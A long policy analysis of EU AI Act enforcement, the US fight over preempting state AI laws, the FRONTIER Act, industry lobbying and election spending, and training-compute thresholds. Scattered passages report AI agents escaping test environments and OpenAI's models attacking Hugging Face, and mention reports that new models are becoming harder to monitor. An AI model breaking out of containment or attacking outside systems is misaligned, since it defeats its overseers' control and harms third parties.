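Officially, the high-risk rules were delayed because companies did not yet have what they needed to comply. The preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), cites late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The evidence supports this. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed the date. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Some of the standards were also hard to write because, as Reuel and colleagues had pointed out, there was no agreed definition of fairness.

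Missing standards cannot explain everything in the Omnibus, however. They were no reason to soften the training duty, and only a weak one to move machinery into another law. The standards were already late when the Commission's spokesperson ruled out a pause in July 2025, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had hinted in June that she might postpone some parts of the Act. Other pressures probably helped change the Commission's mind.

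Industry lobbying is an obvious possible explanation. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI that year, two-thirds of them with industry, up from 56% in 2019–2022.

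The tech sector's annual spending on EU lobbying has risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). The ten largest tech companies together spend more on lobbying than the ten largest in pharmaceuticals, finance or cars, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

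The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that the two groups also compared the Commission's proposals with companies' position papers, and found that seven of eight major changes closely matched what the companies wanted. The eight include changes to privacy law, and a match alone is weak evidence of influence, for lobbyists as for researchers. The groups found more evidence for one of the privacy changes. Google asked the German government in August 2025 to make it easier for companies to refuse people's requests for their own data, Germany then lobbied for such a change, and the Commission proposed one in November. For the AI Act, the July letter named the remedy before the Commission proposed it, but so did Sweden's prime minister.

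The number of meetings also doesn't match the outcome well, because much of the lobbying in 2023 was against rules for general-purpose models, and those rules were not delayed.

Explaining the delay by US pressure has the same problem. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft guidance for general-purpose models, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules that he considered unfair to American companies. Most of the leading general-purpose models are American, so the US had the most to gain from a delay to the rules for those models, but they stayed on schedule. The high-risk rules, which were postponed, bind many European manufacturers, banks and employers. American threats may have made the EU keener on deregulation, but they do not explain why it postponed the high-risk rules and not the general-purpose ones.

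Worry about competitiveness explains that choice better. Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission argued that Europe was falling behind the United States partly because its companies faced too many overlapping rules. The Commission made simplification a central aim, and the Omnibus repeats the argument. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites competitiveness, innovation and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Draghi's report therefore helped to change AI policy, which counts against the view that reports never do. But its author was also famous, the Commission's president had asked for it, and many companies liked its conclusion.

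Probably no single cause was enough to produce the delay. Because the standards were late, some delay was hard to refuse. The competitiveness agenda made delay politically acceptable, and lobbying is the most likely reason for the changes unrelated to standards.

### Researchers and the rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. National governments added some in late 2022 but left the details to the Commission. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament wrote specific duties for "foundation models", a term that Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had introduced in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Parliament also largely adopted the Stanford definition. The final Act drops the term, but its definition of a general-purpose model still includes the Stanford paper's phrase "self-supervision at scale", which means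 training a model on huge amounts of data without human labels.

Companies tried to weaken these duties during the final negotiations in 2023. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and the US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the three governments' position to "Big Tech's intense lobbying", though France also hoped that Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI.

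The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but stated them in general terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have to evaluate them but would not have to use outside experts, and a voluntary Code of Practice would supply the details. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes this as a severe dilution. The compromise also gave researchers a chance to influence the rules, because the Code had yet to be written.

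### Drafting the Code of Practice

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024, many of them academics. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The vice-chairs included Bommasani, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Anka Reuel, whose paper on missing technical tools had come out a few months earlier. Nearly 1,000 companies, experts and civil society groups could comment on the drafts. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

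The AI Office gave the model developers separate workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complains that civil society was sidelined. In early 2025 Google and Meta publicly attacked the drafts. Some of the text became weaker. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final Code requires every signatory to address four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers only have to consider whether their models pose others. Companies had their own reasons to prefer a shorter list, but there was also a legal argument for dropping discrimination, since the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and much simpler systems also discriminate.

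But the chairs also put back independent evaluation, which lobbyists had kept out of the Act. Under the final Code, developers are to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. These exceptions could be large, but the Code included outside evaluation in the same summer that California's legislature removed compulsory audits from SB 53.

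*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show by some other means that it does. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official standard does.

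### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes, take a model off the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a breach, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

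The Office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on its Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a think tank that published research on general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations.

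The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation, the last of which Microsoft had tried to remove in 2023. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data. According to the German-language report *KI-Angriffe*, Virkkunen later confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

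OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gave the AI Office an early test. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, though he may not have known about the private briefings. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected Europe, and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

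In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Act exempts some research, so the companies may argue that it did not apply to internal tests. The Commission could answer that the companies had failed to assess the risks of those tests.

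Four months without a fine tells us little. The Commission opened its first case against X under another digital law in December 2023 and took two years to fine it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years", so a failure to open any case by early 2027 would be more worrying. The Future Society, Segerie's think tank CeSIA and others want the AI Office to do more than ask developers questions. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computation developers used. Reuel and colleagues had found no method for checking computation in 2024, so this part of enforcement still needs research.

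The AI Office also shares responsibility for the new ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Why one half moved and the other held

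Research shaped the Act's high-risk rules, but mostly in their early stages. In 2019, a group of 52 Commission-appointed experts published ethics guidelines that called for human oversight, robustness, good data governance and transparency. All of these became duties for high-risk systems in the 2021 proposal. The overlap is specific enough to suggest influence, the group is an identifiable link between the research and the Commission, and its guidelines came first. The fourth test, whether the rules would have come anyway, is harder to pass. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before taking office, and the EU had for decades regulated other products through standards and checks before sale. The experts probably affected the list of duties more than the existence of the law.

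The duties themselves are almost unchanged, so little of that influence has been lost for good, apart from its effect on systems that escape the duties during the extra months. In 2025 the high-risk half lacked detailed methods for meeting the duties. That problem belongs in the last row of the table of invented chances near the start of this reference, where an agency has to enforce the rule. Better measures of bias and accuracy would have helped. Faster standards committees and governments that appointed their authorities on time would also have helped, but those are not research problems.

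The evidence of researchers' influence is clearer for general-purpose models. Legislators are unlikely to have invented the phrase "self-supervision at scale", and the Stanford paper was two years older than Parliament's text. The Code names its academic chairs. Governments were already drafting rules for these models before ChatGPT, so some would have come without the researchers. The Code is a better candidate for counterfactual impact, because France, Germany and Italy had wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Commission staff could also have written a code, but they would have been less likely to restore external evaluation against the companies' wishes.

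The Code also seems to have protected the rules from the Omnibus. When Draghi asked for a pause on the high-risk rules in September 2025, he said that most major developers had signed the codes of practice, which had clarified their responsibilities. Companies could no longer claim that nobody knew how to comply. The duties had also applied for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so suspending them would have released companies from commitments they had just made. The rules were easier to administer too, because they needed only one office in Brussels to supervise a few dozen providers, while the high-risk rules needed 27 national systems to supervise many thousands of companies.

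A sceptic would be partly right to say, as with SB 53, that the general-purpose rules survived because negotiators had already weakened them in 2023. But the rules must still have burdened companies, because those that signed the July 2025 letter wanted them paused and Meta refused to sign the Code. The Hugging Face attack does not explain the rules' survival, because Parliament and the Council had finished voting before it happened.

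## Industry money and the fight over overriding state AI laws

Since 2025 much of the American AI industry has asked Congress for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Late technical standards gave the EU a reason besides lobbying to delay its high-risk rules, so we can learn little from that delay about the effect of lobbying alone. The American industry had one specific demand, spent heavily and had the president's support, but by early December 2026 it still had not obtained the law it wanted.

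The industry's case has some substance. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade association's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two states may define the same product differently, and 50 sets of rules are harder for a small company to follow than for Google. But laws on the most advanced models are a poor example of this problem, since California's SB 53 places its most extensive requirements only on large companies. Opponents of overriding state laws also argue that Congress has no rules of its own to replace them.

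### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz then championed a version that would have taken federal funding from states that enforced such laws, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed that provision.

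The industry came closer to winning than that margin suggests. Two days before the vote, Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, with exceptions for child safety and for people's control over their own voice and likeness. She then withdrew from the deal, and once the measure was clearly lost, Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. Green-Lowe favours using must-pass bills, but that route evidently fails when enough members of both parties dislike the measure.

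President Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Butler directs, replied that the commission has no such power.

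At least one state gave way before any court had settled the question. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a milder replacement based on notices to consumers. Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the Act since they passed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change. In Utah, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent, but it failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "unfixable". Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the trade association's request for a veto.

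### The FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would override state laws that "impose undue burdens", but states would keep their general consumer laws, child protections, zoning powers and control over their own use of AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. Blackburn, who had blocked the moratorium, was by then leading a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and artists. She seems to have objected less to preemption itself than to how little the moratorium offered in return.

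Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a larger trade in a 269-page draft of 4 June. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, and in return would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software and technology trade associations among the supporters. Safety groups mostly liked the new requirements for developers but opposed the limit on state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. A letter from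 203 state lawmakers in 42 states also opposed preemption.

The sponsors then split up the draft and, on 23 July, introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The table shows how the terms changed, based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office for the July bill and on press accounts for the rest.

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November outline |
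|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Three-year freeze on laws about how companies develop models | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports; the summary mentions no expiry date | Stricter state laws stand; weaker ones give way |
| Outside audits | Every six months for large developers | Yearly for large developers; continuous assessment by a licensed body for very large ones | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
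| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Duty extends to catastrophic risks from models used only inside the company | Wider reporting duties |

The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Neither Biden's executive order nor SB 53 gave officials this power. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a model on those grounds in any other way, which would give developers some protection from the unpublished pressure that Anthropic has faced.

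The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California's law does. According to the summary, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" even if no one is killed or injured. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said SB 53 did not cover. The sponsors introduced the bill ten days after the attack ended, and a statement from Lori Trahan's office cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

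On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline that changed the preemption clause to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She has not released the full text, and its wording will matter because it can be unclear which of two laws is stricter. For example, a state might require incident reports within three days but only where someone was hurt, while the federal law might allow 15 days but include near misses.

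### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are from Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, and the second-quarter figures are from Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
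|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) each spent a record amount on lobbying in the following quarter (Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026)). Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the comparison is inexact.

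As in California, the totals cover everything a company lobbies on, here including child safety, export controls and electricity prices. They also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic backed SB 53, so one can't count its growing budget as pressure against regulation. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that declared spending does not show that any decision changed.

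Fortune (2026) reported that the six companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. That is about 5.5 lobbyists for every advocate Green-Lowe had counted nationwide a year earlier, although some of the 307 work for Anthropic and probably few work only on AI.

### The super PACs

Election money was divided far more evenly. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants a light national rule on AI. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It copied the cryptocurrency industry by running advertisements on subjects such as immigration and the economy that do not necessarily mention AI, according to the Los Angeles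 Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta separately planned to put $65 million into two committees for state elections, $20 million of it in California.

On the other side, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lead Public First, which supports stricter rules. By July its non-profit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The backers of a newer group, Guardrails Alliance, include union members and AI safety researchers.

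Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Supporters of regulation were therefore well funded in the federal races, though much of their money came from a company that the regulation would bind. Opponents would have the higher total if Meta spent everything it planned to.

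The most expensive contest was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost, although groups that favour AI safety spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). The winner, Micah Lasher, got 39% of the vote and promised to follow neither side. Because more money was spent for Bores than against him, his defeat is weak evidence that the industry can buy a result. It could still deter other legislators, who may remember only the money spent against him.

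Leading the Future also lost some support over it. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act, also won a House seat. Their AI bills did not prevent either man from winning, but the results do not show that the bills helped, since Democrats did well almost everywhere.

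Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won, with two races still undecided at the time of the count. Of Public First's 17, 10 won. The difference mostly reflects whom they backed. Leading the Future preferred safe seats, while Public First supported several Republicans who lost in a bad year for their party. If 40 of Leading the Future's candidates had each had a 95% chance of winning without the group's money, and the other eight a 50% chance (invented figures), the expected number of winners would have been 42.

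The network did badly when it entered close general elections. It and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Some winning candidates also disappointed their backers. Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose, after more than $2 million in advertisements for his campaign.

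Most of the money was spent in primaries, which was probably sensible. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whose research on doorstep persuasion Segerie cites, pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising change almost no votes in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot choose between candidates by party.

### What the midterms say about AI

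The Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

The 56% is hard to interpret because the question covered both AI and data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same figures, 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", as answers about data centres alone. A voter worried about her electricity bill and a voter worried about losing control of AI would have given the same answer. Local votes show that the worry about electricity bills is real. Voters sided against the industry on all but one of 41 local measures to restrict data centres (Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*), but no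 ballot measure dealt with audits of AI models.

People also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. But when a pre-election poll asked Wisconsin voters to choose among several issues, they ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concluded from the network's exit poll that they were not the most crucial issue. Voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway.

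Exit polls can therefore support the claim that opposing AI companies is now popular, but they provide little evidence of what voters want a law on advanced models to contain. That popularity may still matter more to whether such a law passes than its details do, because a legislator who expects voters to punish a vote for the industry has less reason to worry about an industry super PAC.

### Influence that spending totals miss

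Companies can also influence policy without winning a vote. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande studied regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies pursue it. The experts worried mainly that capture could lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasise some policy goals.

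Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten named academic capture (influence over researchers, for example through funding), and nine named information management (control over what policymakers and the public learn). These are the perceptions of a small group, and the study did not measure how often such influence changes a decision.

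The preemption fight fits their ranking fairly well. The industry lost the votes but did much to set the agenda, since Congress spent a year and a half discussing whether to override state laws that mostly did not exist yet. Even Trahan, who wanted stronger safety duties, began with a draft that accepted a freeze. The trade association CCIA also gave officials an estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption.

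In an older theory of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. Critics of Anthropic suspect that it supports safety laws for this reason. The FRONTIER Act would be poorly suited to that purpose, because its heaviest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Few challengers would meet those thresholds, while Anthropic and its largest rivals might.

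### Where research entered the bill

Research reached the FRONTIER Act mainly through state law. Hendrix cites lawyers at DLA Piper who say the June draft appears to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models. States had therefore already debated the safety frameworks and incident reports before they reached Congress, and that debate included the report Newsom commissioned. These ideas survived the veto of SB 1047, which is influence that a count of enacted bills would miss.

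A more distinctive borrowing is the licensed verification body, a private organisation that the government approves and the developer hires. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed something very similar in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which governments would license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Clark worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic, so the idea came partly from inside the industry. The paper probably had some influence, because it came first and the design is unusual. The bill would probably have included some form of audit without the paper, since SB 1047 did in 2024. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes no opponent of audits and reports a Democratic congressman's view that both the large developers and safety advocates support them.

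There is no sign that this research decided any vote in Congress. The moratorium included no audit or incident-reporting requirements for senators to assess, and they argued mainly about states' rights, children and artists. The House has not voted on the FRONTIER Act. So far, the research has given Trahan something to ask for in a negotiation that began for other reasons.

### What Congress can do in 2027

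From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings, subpoena companies and decide which bills advance. But to pass a law, Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member votes and no Democrat defects. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the old Congress ends in early January, so someone will have to reintroduce it.

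The need for broad agreement usually helps companies, because it is easier to stop a bill than to pass one. It hurts them on preemption, because they need a new law and state laws stand if Congress does nothing. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, which makes further state laws more likely. Industry therefore has more reason than in 2025 to accept federal audits in exchange for a uniform rule. Trahan's floor would require the audits without giving industry that uniform rule, which may explain why her Republican co-author has held back.

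A narrower bill may have better odds. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to write legislation, according to Lau and colleagues. But when Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, discussed preemption on a panel on 1 December, none of them predicted a comprehensive law within a year (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers said legislators would first have to define what an AI audit measures and against which standard. He has an interest in delay, but the question is fair, and researchers are better placed to answer it than lobbyists or voters.

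## Training-compute thresholds, from papers into law

The FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act all define which models they cover partly by a compute threshold, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Researchers proposed such a threshold before Biden's executive order used one, and lawmakers have continued to use them since the order was revoked.

### Why researchers chose training compute

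Some safety duties, such as protecting a model from theft, need to start before or during training, when nobody can test the finished model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) therefore looked for a definition that developers could apply before a model existed. One option was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". Such a rule is simple and objective, and developers know in advance whether it applies. Because computation is expensive, the rule also mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. The paper also listed drawbacks and made no definite recommendation.

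Two fuller defences came too late to have given Biden's order its threshold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in February, less than four months after the order. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it depends on physical chips that a few companies make and that governments can count. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* after EU legislators had also settled on a threshold. They added that outsiders can check how much compute was used in training, since a cloud company can see how many chips a customer is running, and for how long, without seeing the model. Training compute is also hard to game. A developer might tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting training compute while using the same methods usually produces a worse model.

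Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk, but each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8, a figure made up for illustration, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

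Training compute is much more closely linked to cost. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip, using low-precision arithmetic, performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. On those assumptions, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 35 million chip-hours and costs $69 million, or $104 million if failed runs and bugs add 50%. Reaching 10^25 costs a tenth as much.

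### Calculating a model's training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

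Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only 36% of the American figure of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. On Clark's assumptions, including his allowance for failures, the computation for the original model would cost about $38 million.

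A regulator can check this estimate against one based on the hardware. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed. Training would take about 66 days, so the regulator would have reason to question a report of only 30 days on the same chips. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers report both estimates.

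Detecting undeclared training runs is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest registering large computing clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared computation. They think thorough checking would probably need new laws or international agreements.

The threshold is a total number of operations, although news reports sometimes describe it as a speed. For example, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* gives the American figure as 10^26 operations per second.

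### The thresholds in law

| Instrument | Threshold | Duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
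| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish basic safety information and report incidents; the largest companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Close to SB 53 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, with the heaviest duties for the largest companies | Not passed; lapses in early January 2027 |

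The EU also uses a lower threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce language, or images or video from text, according to PPC Land. Providers of these models have the lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

In the EU, crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which the developer may try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. The EU can therefore correct the threshold when it wrongly includes a model or misses one. SB 53 gives California's officials no similar power.

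### Who chose the numbers

*Frontier AI Regulation* mentioned the 10^26 figure in July 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed it to the Senate that September, and the order adopted it in October. The published record doesn't show who chose it for the order. The paper estimated in a footnote that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more, and SB 1047 later used $100 million as its second threshold. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who thinks the measure is becoming obsolete, told KSL that it emerged in "good faith" before the order.

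Some of the companies the threshold would cover helped develop the idea. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also lists AI developers among the early supporters of a threshold. This could be a sign of regulatory capture, though the first duties would have fallen on those same companies.

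The origin of the EU's 10^25 threshold is even less clear. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, explains that legislators added it during negotiations on the Act, after ChatGPT had appeared. Erben and colleagues could say only that legislators had "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, had advised on the Act since 2020 and may have helped choose the threshold, but no public document records this.

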